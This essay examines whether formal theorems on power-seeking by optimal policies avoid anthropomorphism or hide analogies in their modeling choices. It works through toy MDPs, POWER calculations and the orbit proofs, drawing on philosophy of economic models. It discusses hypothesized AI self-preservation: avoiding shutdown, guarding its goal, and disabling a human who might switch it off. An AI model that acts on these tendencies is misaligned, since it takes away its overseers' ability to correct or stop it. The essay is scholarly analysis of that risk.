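# Formal power-seeking theorems: do they remove analogy or move it into modeling choices?

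## The claim that most goals favor power, and the charge of anthropomorphism

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. An agent wants a final goal, such as winning at chess, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with something else. The usual example of an instrumental goal is staying in operation, since an agent can do little for any goal while it is off. Other candidates are money, computing power, information and open options, and writers on AI safety tend to call all of these power. If the claim is right, people could predict something about a very capable AI system without knowing what it wants. The claim is also a main reason for the worry that such a system might take control from humans.

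The case for instrumental convergence was informal for some years, but researchers have since proved theorems about it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the most influential ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in certain mathematical environments, most reward functions (assignments of numbers that stand in for goals) make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They wanted, among other things, to settle a dispute with critics who held that people fear power-seeking machines because they picture machines as people. Whether the theorems settle it depends on the assumptions behind the proofs.

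### The argument from many goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by its own standard. If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to guard the goal. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

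The argument assumes an agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal, and Omohundro supported this assumption with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and others can take its money. Competitors in markets and in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but a system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove all its inconsistencies. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Philosophers still dispute that step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents are rational in this sense but doubts the arguments that every well-optimized agent must be.

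No step of this reasoning mentions a human being, but Omohundro presented it with human comparisons that a reader could remember instead of the argument. In the same talk, he warned that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and he likened a robot that tampers with its own win counter to an alcoholic taking a drink. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he compared the drives to those of humans and animals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he extended them to committees, companies and bacteria, and denied that they belong only to systems that evolved.

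The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to separate the claim that most goals favor power from assumptions about human psychology. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them. Bostrom argued that an AI's motives could be less human than a space alien's, because the alien at least evolved, whereas an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. For example, filing a tax return serves almost any goal a person has, but people don't have a drive to do it.

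Later writers quote Bostrom's version of the claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values makes an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals" and in many kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. Self-preservation is an example, because an agent whose goal concerns the future can often help achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom adds a qualification that someone thinking only of humans might have missed. Because software can copy itself, it may have little reason to protect any particular copy and more reason to protect its goal.

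### The reply that machines never evolved

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019 by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. They argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. In their view, humans confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance and so have offspring. They argued that natural selection gave organisms a survival instinct, which AI systems lack because they did not evolve that way. They added that orangutans are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

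The critics' argument is persuasive against the idea of a built-in survival instinct, a point Bostrom had conceded seven years earlier. It is much weaker against the chess robot example, because the robot has no such instinct and doesn't need one. The critics' evidence also relies on a comparison with animals, though different ones.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed the objection in a public online exchange that followed the essay. He described a toy model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. Pressing the button is part of the optimal solution, even though the model includes no emotion or instinct. Zador questioned whether it is optimal, since people might retaliate against a robot that attacks them. Russell answered that it is optimal in the model as he had defined it. LeCun thought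 that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that instrumental goals influence behavior much more weakly than built-in ones do.

Russell was right about his model, but Zador was asking whether the model resembles the world, which couldn't be answered by any calculation inside the model. Alexander Turner, lead author of the theorems, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants had missed their real subject. He thought they should have been debating how probable it is, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, that seeking power is optimal or that a system learns to seek it. That debate would have been clearer, but someone would still have had to choose the environment and the beliefs.

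A subtler version of the charge applies even to people who don't believe in robot instincts. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reports the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that instrumental convergence only seems plausible because people tend to anthropomorphize. On this view, the mistake is to conclude that money, survival and freedom of movement would help with nearly any goal because they help with nearly any goal a human is likely to have.

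Turner and colleagues cite both camps in their introduction and reply that power-seeking tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries". The graph is a diagram of situations joined by arrows, and the symmetry is that one part of the diagram contains a relabeled copy of another. The proofs concern such diagrams, and people appear only in the surrounding explanations. Turner and colleagues write that money is power, that a physically restrained person has little power, and that surviving is power-seeking relative to dying. These remarks are reasons to call a certain formula "power" and a certain kind of dead end in a diagram "shutdown", but they are not steps in the proofs.

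The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but we still need a reason to accept the assumptions as a description of AI systems. Tarsney notes that the existing theorems assume a fairly specific form of goal, a sum of rewards collected over time in which later rewards count for less, and that they also assume a good deal about the situations an agent faces. A comparison with humans could still be the reason for accepting assumptions like these, in which case the proof would have moved the comparison into its assumptions rather than removed it.

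### A robot in a hallway

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about Markov decision processes, or MDPs. A simple MDP can describe a household robot that starts in a hallway. The states are the situations that the modeler has chosen to distinguish, in this case hallway, kitchen, study and off. An action is something the robot can do in a state. In the hallway, it can walk to the kitchen or press its own off switch. In the kitchen, it can stay or walk to the study, and in the study, it can stay or walk back to the kitchen. Off is a terminal state, which means the robot cannot leave it.

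Transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. If the kitchen door sticks one time in ten, walking to the kitchen gets the robot there with probability 0.9 and leaves it in the hallway with probability 0.1. The process is Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A reward function represents the robot's goal by giving each state a number. In this example, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each time step it spends in the study, 0.6 for each step it is off, and 0 for each step in the hallway or kitchen. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible.

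Suppose the door works. If the robot presses the switch, it collects 0.6 on every step from the next one onward, for a discounted total of 0.6γ/(1 − γ). If it walks through the kitchen to the study and stays there, it collects nothing on the next step and 1 on every step after that, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ). Walking gives the larger total exactly when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 8.1 for the study and 5.4 for switching off, so the optimal policy is to walk. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.6, so the optimal policy is to switch off.

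This model doesn't assume that the robot prefers to stay on. If the off state has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, pressing the switch is optimal at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Roughly, Turner and colleagues keep the transitions between states fixed, rearrange the rewards among the states, and count how often each action is optimal.

The toy example also follows a convention of these MDPs, which give a terminal state a reward like any other state. The robot therefore keeps receiving reward in the off state forever, although a machine that is off would seem to receive nothing. This convention comes from the formalism rather than from studying machines.

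### Useful, pursued, and pursued by this system

Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would help them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

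A defender of the theorems can fairly reply that the reward function in an MDP is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about, so an agent with scruples about robbing banks would assign low reward to states in which it has robbed one. If the agent acts optimally, there is then no difference between what is useful for its goals and what it pursues. But this reply works only if the modeler's states record whether a robbery took place, and it leaves open how many of the agents people actually build would have such scruples.

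Claims about most goals may not apply to a particular trained system. Bales and colleagues point out that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain the goals of future systems. Power could be useful for most possible goals but useless for the goals those systems end up with, in which case instrumental convergence would be true but irrelevant to them. A trained system might also lack goals in the relevant sense. Even a system that seeks some power need not seek much. Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe depend on the claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is far stronger than Goal Pursuit.

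The theorems are closest to the claim about usefulness, because they concern how many reward functions make an action optimal. Turner and colleagues move toward the claim about pursuit by treating optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". They leave extending the results to learned policies for future work, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. Yet in their discussion they write that agents which maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This is a claim about what agents would do to people, and much besides the theorem must hold before it applies to any machine.

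The charge of anthropomorphism depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that certain things are useful for most goals, the objection is that someone chose those things by looking at human lives. If the claim is that machines will pursue them, the objection is that people are imagining machines that have wants, and single-minded ones. If the claim is about a particular system, the objection would be that an observer has attributed a motive to it without checking what training produced. A proof might answer one of these objections without answering the others.

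### What the answer could be

The formal theorems may have removed the analogy. If so, each assumption is either a harmless definition or has support that doesn't rely on any familiar agent. Tarsney tries to give this kind of support for the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He defends the assumption as an account of what instrumental rationality means, compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

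The analogy may instead have moved into the modeling choices. The modeler has to decide that shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, that rewards may fall on any state as easily as on any other, and that a capable system behaves like an optimal policy. If the best reason for any of these choices is that death is permanent for humans, or that clever people are good at getting what they want, then the charge of anthropomorphism still applies to the model's setup. Thorstad makes the related point, under the heading "Nothing from nothing," that conclusions about how agents behave need substantive assumptions about those agents.

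It is also possible that the analogy has moved into the explicit assumptions of an MDP, where people can test it. A critic can split the off state into several states, lower the discount rate or replace the optimal policy with a trained one, and then see whether the result holds. A likeness to humans may have suggested an assumption, but that would matter less once someone had checked the assumption against the systems in question. The discount rate might pass such a test while the treatment of shutdown fails it.

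## How an analogy can hide in a mathematical model

Anyone who applies a theorem about MDPs to a real robot has to judge that the robot is enough like the model, even if the theorem is sound. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of judgment mostly in physics and economics, where people regularly learn from models they know to be false.

### What a model shares with its target

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the analogies between a model and its target, the thing it represents, into three kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with an old model of gases that treats molecules as tiny billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties the two share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as color, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of properties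 not yet known to be shared or not, which once included whether molecules scatter off one another as billiard balls do.

Neutral analogies make a model useful for research because they suggest what to look for, but they can also mislead. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron.

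Hesse also distinguished material analogies, in which two things share concrete features, from formal analogies, in which they fit the same mathematics. The same equation describes a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, although they look nothing alike. Some formal analogies are worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same basic logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. For instance, in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

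Oscillation follows from the equation that the pendulum and the circuit share, whereas flocking doesn't follow from "same color as". This difference helps defenders of the power-seeking theorems, because the theorems' conclusions follow from a mathematical structure and are true of any machine that has it, however little the machine resembles a person. But someone has to establish that the machine has the structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule makes analogies reliable, and that each one depends on particular facts about the target, which people have to investigate case by case.

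### From a model market to real markets

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asked how we can learn anything about the world from an economist's unrealistic model. One of his two main examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Each seller knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is measured in money and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so it seems every car should be sold.

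Suppose the price is p, below the maximum. Only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer values the average car at 3/2 × p/2, or 3p/4, which is less than p, so nobody buys. A higher price doesn't help, and the market collapses. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade goes ahead.

Akerlof wanted to make claims about insurance, credit and hiring as well as this imaginary market. Sugden argued that deduction alone can't support such claims. We could guarantee that a claim is true by adding every assumption of the model as a condition, but then, he wrote of a similar case, "it is a theorem" and no longer a claim about the world. The step from model to world is inductive, like using evidence about housing in Baltimore and Detroit to draw a conclusion about housing in Cleveland, and it depends on a significant similarity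 between the model and the world. Sugden thought we could be more confident in this step when the model describes a credible world, one that could be real given what we know about how things work. He compared such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but believable.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013), in *Economic Models as Analogies*, treat a proved result as a "theoretical case". On their account, an economist making a prediction weighs theoretical cases, experiments and historical examples by how similar each is to the problem at hand. This judgment of similarity is not part of the formal model, and readers may disagree with the model's author about it. Gilboa and colleagues offer this as a description of what economists do and don't claim it is the best method.

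They also point out that wording affects the judgment. Economists can describe a consumer as someone who maximizes a numerical function, or as someone who can compare any two options and whose preferences never go in circles. With finitely many options, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Yet a reader who doubts that shoppers maximize functions may readily believe that their preferences don't go in circles. The second description makes the model seem more like real people without any new evidence about them.

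### Which assumptions a result needs

Robustness analysis means rederiving a result under different assumptions to see which ones it needs. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) sort a model's assumptions by role. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeler thinks are really at work, such as sellers knowing more than buyers. Galilean assumptions remove other causes, such as guarantees and brand names, which protect real buyers. Tractability assumptions, which probably include the even spread of quality, only make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when someone replaces one tractability assumption with another, it may be an artifact of the mathematics.

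Suppose that in Akerlof's model a car is worth k times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, buyers value the average car on sale at kp/2, which is less than p only if k is less than 2. If k is greater than 2 and buyers have enough money, every car can sell at a price equal to the maximum quality, even though sellers still know more than buyers. So the market collapses only if buyers can't tell how good each car is and the gap between the two valuations is fairly small. Sugden thought the model's figure of 1.5 for k was representative enough of people who trade cars. That may be right, but someone who applied the model to a market in lifesaving drugs would have to check the figure again.

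Philosophers disagree about how much robustness proves. Sugden noted that robustness analysis compares models only with other models, so it can't by itself justify conclusions about the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, replied that this objection treats models too literally as substitutes for real systems. They see modeling as reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a check on how reliable that reasoning is. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that a result becomes more credible when models with different false assumptions all produce it, much as a measurement does when independent instruments give the same reading. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models can't be independent in the way this requires. Even if Harris is right, robustness analysis can still find the assumptions a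 result depends on, which is all we need from it when looking for hidden analogies.

### Where a likeness can enter

An analogy can influence which formal objects a modeler chooses before any theorem is proved. Sugden's other main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coins on a board of 64 squares. A coin might be "content" if at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. A coin that isn't content moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. The coins end up in sharply separated clusters, even though each would be content in a local minority. Schelling chose to represent a household as a coin with a threshold. Turner and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they represented an intelligent agent as an optimal policy.

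Names can also introduce an analogy. Schelling usually wrote of dimes and pennies, but Sugden noticed that he also called a coin "he", gave the coins "colours" and wrote that an unhappy coin "gets up and moves". The coins would form the same clusters whatever they were called, but a reader who pictures uneasy neighbors will find it easier to believe that real cities work this way. The words "power" and "shutdown" could have a similar effect on readers of the power-seeking theorems. Readers can guard against this by replacing such words with neutral labels and checking whether the argument for applying the theorem is still convincing.

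Modelers also judge definitions by intuition. Turner and colleagues compare their measure of power with an older one, empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They count it as an advantage that their measure's results are intuitive in situations where empowerment's are not. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that an argument seems intuitive when its steps resemble cases we already know, and most cases of power we know involve people. Intuition is a reasonable guide to whether a formula matches the ordinary word "power", but it is much weaker evidence that the quantity matters for machines.

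Finally, an analogy can enter when someone applies a finished result to a new target. Gilboa and colleagues discuss Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers stay in school longer to signal their ability to employers. They expect a student who knows the model to see why a lawyer new in town might sign a five-year lease when a six-month lease was available at the same rate. The student might even work out why a peacock carries a heavy tail. The peacock doesn't plan to signal anything, but the model applies because natural selection can favor a burdensome signal, just as calculation leads the worker to choose one. Similarly, a theorem about optimal policies might apply to trained systems if training plays the role that optimization plays in the mathematics.

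### Three tests for a hidden analogy

Here, a modeling choice hides an analogy if the conclusion depends on that choice and its only basis is a likeness to familiar agents. Many assumptions have a different basis. If a robot's controller accepts exactly four commands, a modeler who gives the robot four actions is relying on an engineering fact. Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, which simplifies the mathematics and has nothing to do with people. Convenience is no reason to believe an assumption, but a modeler can address this by varying the assumption and checking whether the result changes.

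The definition suggests two tests. A hidden analogy must affect the conclusion, so we can ask whether the result survives a redescription that fits the known facts equally well and leaves out nothing relevant to the question. The likeness must also be the only ground for the modeling choice, so we can ask whether we can justify the choice without referring to a familiar agent. Hesse's neutral analogies suggest a third test, which is whether observation could show the choice to be wrong. If it could, the likeness is a conjecture that people can drop if it fails.

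Schelling's square grid probably passes the redescription test. Sugden ran the model on a computer with various settings and kept finding segregation. He expects the same result on a board of triangles or hexagons, although he has no proof. If he is right, it doesn't matter that real cities aren't grids.

The coins' preferences about their neighbors need more support, because the coins don't form clusters without them. Sugden says psychological and sociological evidence supports the assumption that many people have at least mild preferences of this kind, though he also appeals to common experience. A survey could show that the residents of a particular city don't have them. The model is about people, so the modeler wants the coins to resemble them, and the test of whether an assumption can be justified without mentioning a familiar agent doesn't apply.

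That test does apply if the target changes. A biologist might use the same board to explain why two kinds of bacteria form separate patches in a dish. The simulated bacteria would cluster just as the coins did, but the biologist would need a reason to think that real bacteria move away when the other kind outnumbers them. A repellent chemical released by the other kind would be a good reason. If the only reason were that people feel awkward when outnumbered, the model would contain a hidden analogy, even with the rule written in symbols. The biologist could still find the mistake by watching the bacteria under a microscope, but a choice that failed all three tests would be much harder to correct.

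### If every applied model relies on likeness

If Sugden and Gilboa and colleagues are right, every applied model needs a judgment of similarity. Someone could then object that saying a theorem relies on an analogy is no criticism, since the calculations used to design a bridge rely on one too.

A model's likeness to the world matters much less when it isn't the only support for the model's conclusions. Sugden observes that a structural engineer can learn about a new design from a theoretical model because the general theory of such structures is already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones holds that many models begin as analogies, but that we judge a model by how well it helps us predict and explain a phenomenon.

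Independent support for a model's assumptions is easier to find in some fields than in others. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that in physics, fundamental theory can in principle show how much distortion each idealization introduces, whereas economics has no such theory. There is none for the behavior of AI agents either. But AI researchers can train a system many times under different conditions and watch what it does, which economists can rarely do with a market. This lets AI researchers test some assumptions that an economist would have to leave to judgment.

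## What the theorems prove, step by step

To find the modeling choices that the power-seeking theorems depend on, we need to know what the theorems compare and how the proofs work. A game with five states is enough to explain most of the mathematics. The game comes from a post on TurnTrout, Alexander Turner's website, about an early version of the theorems.

### The waiting game

An agent begins in a state called start, where it can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, and the agent keeps collecting the reward of whichever one it reaches.

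The agent has three possible routes. Turner and colleagues describe a route by its visit distribution, which records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later time counting for less. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9. An agent that takes the candy is in start at step 0, which counts as 1. It is in candy at every later step, which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. The three visit distributions are:

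| Route | Start | Wait | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the candy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then chocolate | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Wait, then hug | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

In general, the entry for a state is the sum, over all time steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in that state at step t. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. We find a route's value by multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results. If candy has a reward of 1, chocolate has 0.8 and the other states have 0, the candy route is worth 9 and the chocolate route is worth 6.48.

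The table depends only on the environment, so it stays the same when the rewards change. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no choice of rewards makes it the single best one, and they set the dominated ones aside. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighboring states, alternating between them forever is dominated, because settling in one of them is always at least as good.

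### How often waiting is optimal

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal and model that ignorance by drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The optimality probability of an action is the chance that an optimal policy takes it, and we can calculate this for waiting.

Every route includes start, so the reward for start doesn't affect the choice. After we drop it and rescale, taking the candy is worth c, the reward for candy. Waiting is worth (1 − γ)w + γm, where w is the reward for the wait state and m is the larger of the rewards for chocolate and hug. Because c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below any number x in that range is x. So the chance that waiting is optimal equals the average value of (1 − γ)w + γm. The average of w is 1/2 and the average of m is 2/3, so the optimality probability of waiting is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3,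 which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/6.

When γ is near 0, only the next state's reward matters, and waiting is optimal with probability 1/2. When γ is near 1, almost all the value comes from the state where the agent ends up. The three end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal with probability 2/3.

The same reasoning works for larger games. TurnTrout applies it to a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which one move leaves five final boards reachable and every other move ends the game. For an agent that cares enough about the future, the move that continues the game has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each other move has a 10% chance.

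These figures depend on how we assigned the rewards. If only candy ever had a reward, taking the candy would always be optimal. Turner's early theorems excluded such cases by assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The version that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, doesn't need this assumption.

### How to calculate POWER

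The theorems make two kinds of claim about an action, that it tends to be optimal and that it tends to lead to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the maximum total discounted reward an agent can collect from s under the reward function R. E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The discount weights on the remaining rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + ..., add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor at the front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without that factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

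Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in a small environment, again with independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can call the states A, B and C:

- A is a terminal state. If its reward is r, the optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and rescaling gives r again, and the average of r is 1/2. A therefore has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.
- At C, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there. It settles in whichever has the higher reward, so the POWER of C is the average of the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3.
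- At B, the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state that sends it straight back. If the neighbor has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The POWER of B is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

So C has more POWER than B, and B has more than A, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. This doesn't establish whether the ordering matches what people mean by power. In the waiting game, the wait state has a POWER of 2/3 and candy has 1/2.

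One action seeks more POWER than another if the average POWER of the states it leads to is at least as high. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than taking the candy. But POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the agent is certain to have a goal that rewards only A, A has the highest possible POWER, even though the agent can't do anything there.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

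Someone could therefore defend almost any conclusion by choosing the right distribution. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each distribution with rearranged versions of itself.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 to candy and 0 to every other state. Moving the 1 to each of the other states in turn produces five reward functions, including the original, and this set is called the orbit of the reward function. Suppose the agent also maximizes its average reward per step over the long run, so that only the end state matters. Taking the candy is then strictly better if the reward is on candy, and waiting is strictly better if it is on chocolate or on hug. The two actions tie if the reward is on start or wait, because the agent passes through those states too briefly for the reward to affect its average. Waiting is therefore strictly better for two of the five reward functions,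 and taking the candy for one.

The result is similar for a less artificial goal. If the five states have five different rewards, there are 120 ways to assign the rewards to the states. Each of the three end states has the highest reward of the three in 40 of these assignments, so waiting is strictly better in 80 and taking the candy is strictly better in the other 40.

A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions we get by rearranging which states receive which rewards. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, rearranging them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. Our earlier calculation used such a distribution.

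Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting the members of an orbit. One quantity is at least as large as another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. A known reward function counts as a distribution that puts all its probability on that function, so the results also cover the rearrangements of any single goal.

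### Why the larger set of options can't lose the count

The proofs depend on one set of options containing a copy of another. Suppose we pair up some of the states and swap the two in each pair, leaving the others alone. If this turns every visit distribution in a smaller set into one in a larger set, the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

For example, we can change the waiting game so that the agent has to unwrap the candy first. It can now go from start to unwrap and then to candy, or from start to wait and then to chocolate or hug. If we swap unwrap with wait and candy with chocolate, the candy route becomes the chocolate route. The options after waiting therefore contain a copy of the option after unwrapping, plus the hug.

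Suppose that unwrapping is strictly better under some reward function. We can swap the rewards in the same way, so that wait gets the old reward for unwrap, chocolate gets the old reward for candy, and the reverse. The argument then has three steps:

1. The chocolate route is now worth what the candy route was worth before, so waiting is worth at least that much.
2. The candy route is now worth what the chocolate route was worth before. That was less than the old value of the candy route, since unwrapping was strictly better.
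3. Waiting is therefore strictly better under the new reward function.

Every reward function that favors unwrapping thus has a partner in its orbit that favors waiting. No two reward functions share a partner, because swapping the rewards back recovers the original. So at least as many reward functions favor waiting as favor unwrapping. The general proofs apply the same argument to distributions and to environments with chance events.

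The argument works whether or not the rewards are realistic, but only if the two sides match exactly. They don't match in the original waiting game, where the agent reaches candy one step sooner than chocolate. Suppose γ is 0.5, candy has a reward of 1, chocolate has 0.9 and the other states have 0. On the rescaled measure, taking the candy is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.45. If we swap the rewards for candy and chocolate, taking the candy is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.5, so taking the candy is still better.

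Without the match, the conclusion can fail. TurnTrout describes an environment in which one path leads immediately to a state with no further choices, and a longer path leads to a choice between two end states. With a low discount rate and independent rewards that tend to be high, the path without choices is optimal more often than not. This is because the longer path is worth a weighted average of several rewards, and an occasional low reward pulls the average down.

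### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. Suppose the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most such reward distributions, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

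The earlier states B and C meet both conditions. If we swap B with C and B's neighbor with C's neighbor, everything the agent can do from B becomes something it can do from C. From C, it can also move to C's neighbor and stay there, which it can't do from B.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state s. It requires that the visit distributions starting with a contain a copy of those starting with a′. Each of its two conclusions then needs a further condition:

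- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions with bounded rewards.
- If the only way to get from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ is to take one of those actions in s, or an action with identical effects, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

The condition for optimality is needed because the agent may have a third action. If that action also led to some of the swapped states, swapping the rewards would change its value too and might make it the best choice.

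Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If action a also offers a visit distribution that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. The wrapped-candy version of the waiting game meets all these conditions.

Turner gave a more everyday example on the podcast AXRP (2021). Before going to the grocery store, you can call a friend to ask whether they can drive you, or to tell them to get out of your life. If you ask, you can still do everything you could have done after the insult, and you might also get a ride. Turner called the requirement "pretty delicate", because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another.

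### Results for the long run

The theorem about larger sets of end states is easier to apply. It concerns an agent that maximizes its average reward per step, so no finite stretch of time affects the result. The average depends only on the share of its time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The original waiting game has three of these distributions, each with all of the agent's time in one end state, so the extra step before chocolate no longer matters.

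Theorem 6.13 compares two sets, D and D′, of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from its current state. The theorem requires that D contain a copy of D′ and that the non-dominated recurrent state distributions outside both sets not involve any state that appears in either set. Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal long-run outcome. If D also contains a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse claim fails. Proposition 6.12 gives a similar result for POWER when γ equals 1.

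In the waiting game, D contains chocolate and hug, and D′ contains only candy. Swapping candy with chocolate puts a copy of D′ inside D, and hug is left over. There are no other long-run outcomes, so the second condition holds automatically.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also reach another such state, then for most distributions the other outcomes are at least as likely to include an optimal one as staying in the first state is to be optimal. If it can reach a third such state, the reverse claim fails.

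The claim about shutdown follows from this corollary. If the modeler represents shutdown as a terminal state, an agent that enters it can't end up anywhere else. Policies that maximize average reward tend to end up elsewhere, so they tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but drop its score, and they treat the screen after a ghost catches the player as a terminal state. The player has thousands of other long-run outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

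### How strong the results are

"Most" is a weak guarantee. It requires the first quantity to be at least as large as the second in at least half of each orbit, and that half can include ties. If every state has the same reward, for example, the orbit has one member and every action is optimal. The strict parts of the theorems don't strengthen the guarantee for every orbit. They add that the reverse claim fails, which means that the larger set strictly wins in at least one orbit. Turner and colleagues show this using independent and identically distributed rewards.

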